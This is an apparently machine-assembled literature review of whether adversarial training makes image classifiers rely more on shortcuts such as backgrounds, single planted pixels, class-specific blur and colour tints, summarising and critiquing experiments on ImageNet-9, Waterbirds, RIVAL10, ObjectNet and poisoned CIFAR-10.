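### From shape preference to fewer shortcuts

A classifier's preference for shape shows that it uses fewer shortcuts only if the measure of shape is valid, texture is a shortcut for the task, and the classifier did not come to rely more on another shortcut as it relied less on texture. Tests of shape and texture alone cannot check the last condition.

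Accuracy on new kinds of images is an indirect test of shortcut use, since a network that relies less on shortcuts should cope better when incidental correlations break. Liu and colleagues tested their 55 models on several sets of such images, including ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. They found that, within a given architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the sets. They conclude that adversarially trained features are closer to shape and to human perception, but generalise poorly to real changes in the images. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) also notes that more shape-biased networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Part of the drop on new images probably comes from this general loss of accuracy, so the drop doesn't prove that reliance on shortcuts increased, though it is evidence against a large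 overall reduction.

Given the frequency results, adversarial training may increase a classifier's reliance on the background. Backgrounds such as a lake or a forest are mostly coarse structure, which adversarially trained networks favour.

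## Reliance on backgrounds after adversarial training

The linear theory predicts that adversarial training increases reliance on large, visible cues such as backgrounds, especially under ℓ2 attacks and at larger perturbation budgets. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on photographs. Their ℓ2 results agree closely with the prediction, but their ℓ∞ results vary from test to test.

### Twenty networks in two matched series

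They used ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, five models were trained with three-step ℓ2 PGD, five with three-step ℓ∞ PGD, and one with standard training. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on unaltered ImageNet images.

| ℓ2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard) | 69.8 | 75.8 | none (standard) | 69.8 | 75.8 |
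| 0.25 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 0.5/255 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 73.2 | 1/255 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 2/255 | 59.6 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 62.8 | 4/255 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 8/255 | 42.1 | 54.5 |

The falling accuracy complicates any comparison with the standard networks. *Noise or Signal* (2020), which introduced one of the background tests used here, concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, according to the summary in *Corner Cases* (2025). Adversarial training might therefore increase a network's reliance on backgrounds simply by making it less accurate.

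Comparing the two norms largely avoids this problem, because the two networks in each row have similar accuracy. The ℓ∞ network is less accurate in nine of the ten pairs, so if the ℓ2 networks rely more on backgrounds, lost accuracy is unlikely to be the reason.

### Swapping backgrounds on ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 groups some of ImageNet's images into nine broad classes, such as birds and vehicles. It has two versions in which the objects are cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the first, the background comes from another image of the same class, so a bird might move from one tree to another. In the second, it comes from an image of a random class, so the bird might end up on a road. The background gap is a network's accuracy on the first version minus its accuracy on the second.

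Both versions contain cut-out objects with the same pasting artefacts, so the gap measures the effect of breaking the match between background and label. Moayeri and colleagues also left the networks unchanged and mapped their 1,000-class predictions to the nine broad classes. Both choices make ImageNet-9 the cleanest of their tests.

Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger background gap than the standard network of the same architecture. For comparison, *Noise or Signal* found gaps of 6 to 14 points in ordinary networks trained on ImageNet.

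The gap in points understates the effect on less accurate networks. Dividing it by accuracy on the first version corrects for this and gives R, the reliance measure defined earlier. For ResNet-50, reliance on the background nearly doubled, from an R of 0.097 with standard training to 0.189 with ℓ2 adversarial training at a budget of 5.

Five of the ten ℓ∞ networks have a larger gap, as one would expect if the training had no consistent effect. But Moayeri and colleagues report that the gaps grow almost steadily with the budget, so the other five were probably trained with small budgets. If so, mild ℓ∞ training may slightly reduce reliance on backgrounds while strong ℓ∞ training increases it. Ten networks built on two architectures are too few to establish this.

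They repeated the test on a ResNet-50 with twice the width. The gap in points was 50% larger for the version adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 than for the standard version, though some other adversarially trained versions had smaller gaps than the standard one. Five more architectures, including VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, showed the same overall pattern at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

A second experiment on ImageNet-9 helps to explain the result. Each network was fine-tuned once on images with backgrounds typical of their class and once on images with random backgrounds, then tested on images of the same kind, with and without an attack. For the adversarially trained networks, the attack used the same norm and budget as their original training. Every network was more accurate when the backgrounds matched the classes, and in nearly all cases this advantage was larger under attack. Adversarial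 training, which optimises accuracy under attack, should therefore favour reliance on backgrounds that predict the class.

### Waterbirds and the last layer

Moayeri and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on Waterbirds images of birds in their usual surroundings and in the wrong ones. The difference in accuracy was larger than the standard network's for all ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations and for six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations.

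They froze each ImageNet network to preserve its resistance to attack, then trained only a new final layer on ordinary Waterbirds images. Adversarial training had therefore taken place only on ImageNet, whose images lack Waterbirds' 95% correlation between bird and background. The result shows which cues a linear layer picks up most readily from features that adversarial training has already shaped, but not what a network would learn if all its training on Waterbirds were adversarial.

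The larger difference has at least two possible causes. Adversarial training may have made backgrounds easier to identify from the features, or it may have made birds harder to identify, for instance by suppressing fine plumage detail. Either change would make the new layer rely more on the background, but only the first would mean that the network had become better at recognizing backgrounds.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that the choice of labels also matters. It reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird became the spurious feature. The trained networks recognised backgrounds well when no bird was present, but relied on the bird when the two conflicted.

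Retraining the last layer on images in which bird and background are uncorrelated would show whether adversarial training removed useful information about the bird from the networks' features or only changed how the last layer weighted bird and background. If the adversarially trained networks then classified birds as well as the standard ones, the weighting would explain the original difference. If they still did worse, their features would have lost useful information about the bird. Moayeri and colleagues did not report this check.

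The last layer of every network was trained with the same learning rate, weight penalty and number of training passes. If adversarial training changes the size of a network's features, these settings may fit the last layer more completely for some networks than for others, which could change the measured reliance without any difference in what the features encode. However, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also detected dependence on Waterbirds backgrounds by retraining only the linear layer, so the method can find a background shortcut where one exists.

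### Adding noise to the object or to its surroundings

Two further tests use natural photographs without pasting anything. The first is from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022). They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn outline of each object. They then added random noise either inside or outside the outline and measured accuracy in each case.

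Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The score is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so that networks with different tolerance for noise can be compared. All the networks reached at least 90% accuracy on clean RIVAL10 images after receiving a new linear layer, so differences in clean accuracy matter much less here than on ImageNet-9.

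Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of all the model groups that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested, far below standard ResNets. In the later study, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered RFS under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and that larger ℓ2 budgets lowered it further. The earlier paper had found that the budget had little effect, so the evidence that stronger training has a stronger effect is less consistent on RIVAL10 than on the background-swapping tests.

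A network can have a lower RFS without using the background more. Suppose two networks are equally accurate on clean images, and both score 70% with noise on the background. With noise on the object, one scores 40% and the other 60%. Their RFS values are 0.33 and 0.14, although noise on the background lowers their accuracy by the same amount. The second network's RFS is lower because it recognises noisy objects better. Adversarial training could easily have this effect, since it teaches a network to tolerate small changes to pixels.

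In another of the earlier paper's tests, which is less open to this objection, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey and left the objects intact. The two groups that lost the most accuracy were adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. Part of the loss may come from the unfamiliarity of flat grey backgrounds, but better tolerance of noise on the object cannot explain the loss.

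The second noise test uses Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks the core regions of each image with soft masks. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is calculated like RFS, with these regions in place of the object. The networks keep their original last layer. RCS fell as the budget rose under ℓ2 training, but ℓ∞ training did not produce the same fall.

Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that this exception depends on how similar the classes are. Salient ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so a small change may turn one class's typical background into another's. For example, the twigs behind one species of bird look much like those behind another. The ten classes in RIVAL10 are very different, so the change would have to be much larger, such as from sea to road. In their theory, ℓ∞ training increases reliance only on spurious features that vary more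 than the core features, so it should increase reliance on backgrounds on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet.

The conjecture is plausible, but their other results do not clearly support it. Waterbirds has only two classes with very different backgrounds, yet four of the ten ℓ∞ networks showed no increase there. The two noise tests also differ in more than the number of classes. RIVAL10 uses a retrained last layer and outlines drawn by people, while Salient ImageNet uses the original last layer and masks based on the internal features of an adversarially trained network. Such masks may miss fine core details that only standard networks use. Noise on those details would then count as noise on a spurious region, lowering the standard networks' scores and making adversarially trained ones look better by comparison. A more direct test of the conjecture would merge the Salient ImageNet classes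 into ten broad groups and keep the same masks and images.

### Household objects in ObjectNet

ObjectNet consists of photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes. Moayeri and colleagues used the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. The backgrounds differ from those these objects usually have in ImageNet, so a network that relies on backgrounds should do badly.

They divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy, since adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. They then did the same with ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet pictures. The corruptions affect object and background alike and leave the correlation between them intact. On ImageNet-C, the ratio was roughly the same for all the networks. They concluded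 that adversarial training hurts specifically when spurious correlations break.

This argument has three weak points. First, dividing by ImageNet accuracy removes the effect of general accuracy only if accuracy on the two datasets normally rises and falls in proportion. Suppose every network loses 40 points on ObjectNet, however it was trained. The standard ResNet-50 would fall from 75.8% to 35.8%, a ratio of 0.47, and the ℓ2 version with a budget of 5 would fall from 56.1% to 16.1%, a ratio of 0.29. The second ratio would be much lower even if both networks relied on backgrounds equally. It would be fairer to compare adversarially trained networks with standard networks that have equally low ImageNet accuracy.

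Second, the choice of corruptions affects the ImageNet-C result. The study used the noise, blur and digital corruptions but left out the weather group, which includes fog, one of the corruptions that adversarially trained networks handle worst. The constant ratio is also an average over corruptions, so gains on some may cancel losses on others.

Third, ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, and ImageNet-C does not. There is a theoretical reason to expect adversarially trained classifiers to handle such changes poorly. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) analyses a problem much like the one Tsipras and colleagues solved, in which an ℓ∞ adversary pushes the classifier towards a single strong feature. If the features lie on a grid, however, a small shift of the image can hide that feature among the weak ones. A shift of up to three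 pixels in each direction gives it 49 possible positions. The paper proves that resistance to small ℓ∞ perturbations and resistance to such shifts are nearly mutually exclusive in this problem.

Experiments on real networks also show that ℓ∞ training doesn't protect against shifts and rotations. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) searched a grid of rotations and translations for the ones that fooled each network. One ℓ∞-trained network fell from 98.65% accuracy to 1.20%, and another from 80.21% to 6.02%. These worst-case results don't by themselves show that adversarial training made the networks more fragile than standard ones. The later paper describes this added fragility only in some cases, but it is a realistic alternative explanation for at least part of the ObjectNet result.

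A test could separate the effects of pose and background by rotating objects while keeping their usual backgrounds. ImageNet-9 changes the background without changing the pose, so it provides much better evidence about backgrounds than ObjectNet does.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), by a separate group, measured reliance on spurious objects and scenery without pasting, masking or noise. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, it collected 75 real photographs that show something associated with the class but not the class itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, graffiti with no freight car, or a flag with no flagpole.

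The spurious score is the chance that a network gives a class a higher probability on a real image of that class than on one of these photographs. A perfect network scores 1, and one that cannot tell the two kinds of image apart scores 0.5. The two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, while a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.851. None of the dozens of standard networks in the comparison scored below 0.748. One of the adversarially trained networks scored 0.279 for flagpoles, which means that it usually gave the flagpole class a higher probability on a photograph of a flag alone than on one of an actual flagpole.

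The comparison is biased against adversarially trained networks, so these numbers give Moayeri and colleagues weaker independent support than they appear to. The researchers found the spurious features by examining one of the two adversarially trained networks, because its features are easier to interpret than a standard network's. They also used its internal activations to choose the photographs. The test may therefore miss shortcuts that only standard networks use. The second adversarially trained network was not used in the selection and scored almost as low, but it may well have learned features similar to the first's.

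The accuracy problem applies here too, because the adversarially trained networks were right on about 57% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with about 79% for the least accurate standard network. A network that often gives real hummingbirds a low probability will have a lower score even if it never relies on feeders.

The paper's remedy for spurious features gives some evidence that accuracy is not the whole explanation. It subtracts the identified features' contribution from the network's score for a class, without retraining. This raised the spurious scores of the two adversarially trained networks by 0.133 and 0.113 and lowered their accuracy by less than one point. No standard network trained only on ImageNet gained more than 0.05. So the adversarially trained networks probably gave these features more weight, although the correction may transfer less well to networks that encode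 them differently.

Training data also matters. A vision transformer scored 0.850 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.917 when first trained on a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, some of which are the spurious objects themselves. *Corner Cases* describes related work that found that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

### AdvProp and pyramid adversarial training

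Some forms of adversarial training improve accuracy on images from a shifted distribution. The best known is AdvProp, introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan et al., 2019). It trains on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images, with ℓ∞ budgets of only 1 to 4 out of 255.

AdvProp mainly changes batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over a batch of images. Adversarial images produce different averages from ordinary ones, so AdvProp gives each kind its own normalisation layers. The network shares all its other weights between the two, so it still learns from adversarial images. After training, AdvProp discards the layers for adversarial images and processes every test image with the ordinary ones.

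Xie and colleagues applied this method to EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2% on ImageNet, from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A (unusually hard natural photographs) and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with randomised textures. The error score on ImageNet-C fell from 59.4 to 52.9.

Separate normalisation accounts for only part of these gains. The same network trained on the mixture with a single set of normalisation layers reached 40.4% on ImageNet-A, 25.1% on the randomised textures and an ImageNet-C score of 56.0, all better than standard training. The small budget, the unaltered images in the mixture and the size of the network seem to matter too. On ResNet-50, the same mixture without separate normalisation lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

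Extra computation also contributes to AdvProp's accuracy. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that accuracy dropped sharply, to 66.8%, when AdvProp was cut to 15 passes through the data to match the computation used in ordinary training.

None of Xie and colleagues' tests isolates the background. Gains on corrupted or restyled images fit the earlier findings about noise and texture, and could occur while reliance on backgrounds stayed the same or rose. The spurious scores are the closest available check, because *Spurious Features Everywhere* includes three AdvProp networks:

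| Network | Score, ordinary training | Score, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.830 | 0.831 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.834 | 0.826 |

AdvProp made practically no difference to the networks' reliance on these 100 spurious features. The AdvProp networks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones, so an improvement cannot have been obscured by a loss of accuracy. AdvProp therefore seems to avoid the increase in reliance found with ordinary adversarial training, but it doesn't reduce reliance on this kind of shortcut either.

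Pyramid adversarial training perturbs images at several scales at once, so some changes cover whole patches and others single pixels. In principle, this should disrupt coarse cues such as backgrounds more than fine noise alone would. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that the original method raised a vision transformer's accuracy by up to 1.9%. The paper's own version, which needs less compute, improved accuracy on all five shifted test sets it was evaluated on. But better accuracy on shifted images can have many causes, so it doesn't show whether the network now ignores backgrounds. Testing these transformers on ImageNet-9 would be easy and informative.

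### Transformers and CLIP encoders

Nearly all the evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds comes from convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect extends to other models. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that as noise increased, standard transformers shifted their sensitivity towards the object, while ResNets did not. When they fitted a new linear layer on each model's features using images with grey backgrounds, only the transformers reached high accuracy. Transformers may therefore have more information about the object left to use when an adversary attacks their finer cues. However, CLIP training lowered relative foreground sensitivity in both ResNets and transformers, even without an adversary.

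The most relevant recent study, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines a variant of adversarial training that also uses images altered to make the network more confident in the correct label. On ImageNet images, attention maps from a network trained this way overlapped with the background more than those from an ordinary adversarially trained network. This is weak evidence of reliance on backgrounds, because Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had found that such maps look similar across models that differ greatly in their sensitivity to backgrounds.

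Luo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell considerably for many classes, but for others it hardly changed or even rose. Adversarially trained networks therefore rely on backgrounds much more for some classes than for others, and an average gap can hide classes in which the background lowers accuracy. But this result has no standard network for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training increased the reliance.

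They then developed a training method that suppresses the influence of an image's background only when a separate network judges it harmful. On CIFAR-10, it reached 54.56% accuracy under attack, 1.46 points more than their earlier method, which always suppressed the background. But the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so keeping some of the background would improve accuracy even if it were a shortcut. They also tested the method on a vision transformer, measuring accuracy with and without attacks but not reliance on backgrounds.

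No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the background gap in adversarially trained transformers. It is unclear whether anyone has measured it in adversarially trained CLIP encoders, and the ResNet results are no substitute.

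## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the training images

Planting a cue in the training images makes it easier to test the prediction that adversarial training favours cues too large for the adversary to change. The experimenter knows what the cue is, how often it matches the label and how large a change would erase it. Natural backgrounds are hard to use for this test because nobody can say how large a perturbation would turn a photographed lake into a forest. Experiments with planted cues broadly support the prediction, with several exceptions.

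### Choosing the cue and the test

The size of a cue depends on the norm used to measure it. The table gives the largest change needed to remove each of four cues from a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The white patch comes from *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), where it is in a different place for each class. The other three cues appear in the experiments below.

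| Planted cue | Size in ℓ∞ | Size in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise of at most 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| One recoloured pixel | 1 | 1.73 |
| White patch, 4 by 4 pixels | 1 | 6.93 |
| Tint of 0.25 in one colour channel | 0.25 | 8 |

The noise and the single pixel are almost the same size in ℓ2 norm, but the pixel is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 2 can therefore erase either cue, while an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 8/255 can erase only the noise.

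The strength of the correlation between cue and label matters just as much. Many planted cues match the label in every training image, so the network can reach a low loss without learning anything else. *CUDA* (2023) blurred training images with a different filter for each class. After standard training, a ResNet-18 had 18.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when every training image was blurred, and 85.6% when a fifth were left unblurred. Results for perfect correlations may therefore be a poor guide to results for a correlation of 95%, as in Waterbirds.

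An experiment with one planted cue can show that a model relies less on that cue, but detecting a switch to another cue requires planting several, as UrbanCars did for training methods other than adversarial training. Adding one cue can also change how much a model relies on another. *MiMu* (2025) added background and watermark shortcuts to ImageNet-9. Models trained with only the background shortcut generalised worst, those trained with only the watermark did better, and those trained with both were in between. The watermark therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the background.

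At test time, an experimenter can reassign familiar cues to other labels or use new cues. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, compared the two by placing black digits on photographs, with a separate set of photographs for each digit. With four photographs per digit, a small network reached 37.5% accuracy when he reassigned the photographs to other digits and 45.7% when he used new ones. Unlike reassigned photographs, new ones are not associated with a wrong digit, but they may lower accuracy simply because they are unfamiliar.

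Hidayat also counted how often the network answered with the digit paired with the photograph in training. Unlike accuracy alone, this follow rate separates errors caused by the shortcut from other errors. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) uses a similar check with three test sets, in which the cue matches the label, contradicts it or is random. A network that uses only the cue should score 100% on the first set, 0% on the second and at chance level on the third.

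### An easy half and a hard half

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Either half is nearly enough to identify the class, so the digit is a shortcut if the task is to name the vehicle. A GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

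Four standard networks classified the images by the digit alone. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced their AUC from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.54, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. Shah and colleagues call this preference for the easiest rule that suffices "simplicity bias."

They then trained three architectures adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to more than 98%, but they report that the networks still ignored the photographs. Their table seems to contradict this, because it lists about 50% accuracy under a heading for shuffled photographs. That heading is probably a mistake, since *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports 49% to 52% accuracy with shuffled digits after the same kind of training.

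The perturbation budget of 0.3 made this outcome likely because it let the adversary badly damage the core feature but barely alter the shortcut. The shortcut, a digit, has nearly white strokes on a black background, so after a change of 0.3 the strokes are still at about 0.7 and the background is at most 0.3. The core feature, a small photograph, can lose most of its detail, since 0.3 is more than nine times the usual budget of 8/255.

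Tao and colleagues reversed the conditions by letting the adversary rewrite the digit completely but not change the photograph. Networks trained this way reached between 88.6% and 91.2% accuracy with shuffled digits. They did almost equally well with the digits intact, which suggests that they had stopped using the digits. Adversarial training can therefore make a network learn from the photograph, the harder half of the image, but this method required knowing where the shortcut was.

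Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee a switch to harder features. They made artificial data with ten easy features and ten hard ones. The two classes alternate in five bands along each easy feature and in seven along each hard one. A classifier that used only the easy features could withstand ℓ2 attacks of up to 0.30, while one that used all twenty could withstand up to about 0.62.

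With perturbation budgets of up to 0.25, networks with 1,000 units per layer resisted every attack and used only the easy features. At 0.30 and above, they should have used the hard features as well, but training failed and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Doubling the width did not help. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimisation, since a network of this size could represent the better solution.

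### Faint noise that makes photographs "unlearnable"

Some researchers plant shortcuts to protect data. Before publishing photographs, they add faint noise that is linked to each image's label, so that a network trained on copies learns the noise and fails on ordinary images. Datasets altered this way are called unlearnable. Error-minimising noise, a common type, is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation because it lowers the loss, and the network then learns little about the object. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes these perturbations as imperceptible shortcuts and notes that simple linear models can predict labels from many of them.

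Tao and colleagues proved why adversarial training should help. Let 𝒟 be the original images and 𝒟̂ the altered ones. If the planter changed no image by more than ε, every classifier f satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where the left side is the average loss on the original images and the right side is the average loss on the altered images under the worst attack of size ε. The proof needs little more than the observation that each original image lies within ε of its altered copy. The adversary could have chosen the original, so the worst loss it finds is at least as high as the loss there. A classifier with a low adversarial loss on the altered images must therefore do well on the originals.

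The experiments used six altered versions of CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With standard training, a ResNet-18 reached between 9.4% and 61.4% accuracy on ordinary test images. With adversarial training, it reached between 82.8% and 86.7%, compared with 85.2% for adversarial training on unaltered data. Adversarial training therefore removed practically all the damage done by the planted noise, but it did not restore the 94.6% that standard training reaches on unaltered data. Training with random noise instead of the attack barely helped on most versions, so the search for the worst perturbation is essential.

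Restored accuracy shows that a network has learned the objects, but not that it ignores the cue. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a second result, in a model much like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. In one case, a planter raises the weak features' average agreement with the label from η to 3η. An adversary with a budget of 2η can lower it to η again, so the best linear classifier under attack gives the weak features roughly their natural weight. In the other case, the planter reverses the weak features to −η. The same adversary then makes them useless, and their weight becomes zero. Accuracy on the original data improves in both cases, but the classifier drops the planted features only in the second.

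Adversarial training is less effective against the noise used in later work. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its altered images, 21.5 points lower than after training on the originals. The model trained on the originals appears to have had standard training. Adversarial training ordinarily lowers accuracy even on unaltered images, which probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

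### A single pixel

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training image, a cue that is easy to see once one knows where to look. They used the same position and colour for every image in a class, choosing the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images.

ResNet-18s were trained on four versions of CIFAR-10: the ordinary one, one with error-minimising noise of up to 8/255, the one-pixel version, and one with both cues. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary test images, which contain neither cue. Cutout masks a square of each training image, and RandAugment applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes.

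| Training | No planted cue | Faint noise | One pixel | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Standard with Cutout | 94.8 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 24.4 |
| ℓ∞ with Cutout | 84.6 | 84.2 | 24.6 | 23.8 |
| Standard with RandAugment | 94.9 | 51.7 | 71.2 | 39.6 |
| ℓ∞ with RandAugment | 85.5 | 85.1 | 44.9 | 46.2 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 87.7 | 71.0 | 43.3 | not reported |
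| ℓ2, ε = 1 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 50.3 | not reported |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | not reported |

ℓ∞ training removed the damage from the noise completely and left the damage from the pixel in place. The fall from 15.6% to 11.1% in the one-pixel column means little, because both figures are close to the 10% expected from guessing.

The Cutout results are more informative because the standard network trained with Cutout had partly learned the objects. Adding the ℓ∞ adversary reduced accuracy by 37 points on the one-pixel data but by only 10 on data without a planted cue. With RandAugment, the reductions were 26 and 9 points. The network evidently came to depend more on the planted pixel, which the adversary could not change. This is some of the clearest evidence that adversarial training can strengthen a shortcut, but it comes from one architecture, and Wu and colleagues do not report how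 much these results varied between training runs.

In the ℓ2 rows, training on the one-pixel data lowered the network's accuracy by 44 points at a budget of 0.5, by 32 points at 1 and not at all at 2. The pixel's largest possible size is 1.73, so only the largest budget covered the whole cue. But at that budget, even a network trained on data without a planted cue reached only 73.5%, because an adversary strong enough to erase the pixel also erases much of what identifies the object.

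In the column for both cues, accuracy with Cutout was nearly the same under standard training (24.4%) and adversarial training (23.8%). The single-cue columns suggest that the standard network relied mostly on the noise and the adversarially trained one on the pixel. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues did not measure reliance on each cue separately. If it is correct, adversarial training can swap one shortcut for another with little change in accuracy.

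### Blur that differs by class

*CUDA* blurs the training images with a different random three-by-three filter for each class. Unlike the pixel shortcut, this blur covers the whole image, and it can change strong edges far more than faint noise does. A standard ResNet-18 trained on these images had only 18.5% accuracy on ordinary images. The blur itself did not hide the objects, since accuracy was 90.5% when all classes shared one filter. The network trained with class-specific filters scored 99.9% on test images with matching filters and 2.5% when each class was blurred with another class's filter, so it had learned almost nothing except the blur.

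Adversarial training only partly weakened this shortcut. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images rose to 44.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then fell to 32.9% at 8/255 and 19.3% at 16/255. If a larger budget only erased more of the shortcut, accuracy should have kept rising.

Some of the fall occurs because stronger adversarial training generally lowers accuracy. Without a planted cue, a ResNet-18 reached 89.5% at 4/255 in this study and 82.7% at 8/255 in that of Wu and colleagues. The blur therefore lowered accuracy by about 45 points at 4/255 and 50 at 8/255. There is no such comparison for 16/255. The smallest budget may erase the faintest traces of the filter, while larger ones may mainly erase detail in the objects. Accuracy did not fall on 100 ImageNet classes, where it was 38.7% at 4/255 and 40.1% at 8/255.

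### A tint that helps under attack

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether a planted shortcut could make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 (about 64 steps out of 255) to one colour channel, making most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener. The correlation ranged from none to 95% of images having their group's usual tint, and was the same in the training and test images.

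Accuracy rose as the tint became more predictive, and it rose much more under attack, where the difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large as on unattacked images. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had the same effect.

The tint narrows the ten classes to five but cannot identify a single class. An attack too small to change the tint can still make the classifier mistake a dog for a horse, which usually has the same tint. Making it mistake a dog for a cat is harder, because most cats have the other tint.

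Moayeri and colleagues gave these ResNet-18s standard training, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training increases reliance on the tint. Like their fine-tuning experiment on ImageNet-9, it shows only that a predictive shortcut can raise accuracy under attack. They also did not report accuracy with the tints reversed, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy the models lose when the tint is misleading.

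Natural shortcuts can have a similar benefit. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that four models under attack recognised classes with frequency shortcuts more often than other classes. The same shortcuts reduced accuracy on images with a different texture or artistic style.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut. Even adding random noise to the images increased the networks' bias towards colour. A plausible reason is that a digit's colour is the same across many pixels, so it survives the noise better than the digit's shape does.

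### How well the budget threshold holds

In most of these experiments, adversarial training weakens a planted cue that lies within the perturbation budget and keeps or strengthens one that lies outside it. The proof by Tao and colleagues supports the claim about cues within the budget, provided that the network can reach a low adversarial loss. That condition can fail, as it did in Shah and colleagues' collapsed networks. There is no comparable proof for cues outside the budget, and the results for them include more exceptions.

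Adversarial training can weaken some cues even when its budget is well below their size. Tao and colleagues planted several kinds of noise with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 and varied the budget. The best budget was about 0.4 for two kinds that were the same for every image in a class, and about 0.25 for two kinds tailored to each image. A budget of about 0.1 was enough to greatly reduce the effect of noise that used one random pattern per class. The single pixel also lost some influence at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is less than a third of the pixel's largest possible size.

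An adversary can make a cue less useful without erasing it, by making it ambiguous between two classes. This takes a smaller change than replacing one class's cue with another's. Training may shift the classifier toward using the objects even before the adversary can make the cue ambiguous, as soon as the objects give a lower loss under attack than the cue does.

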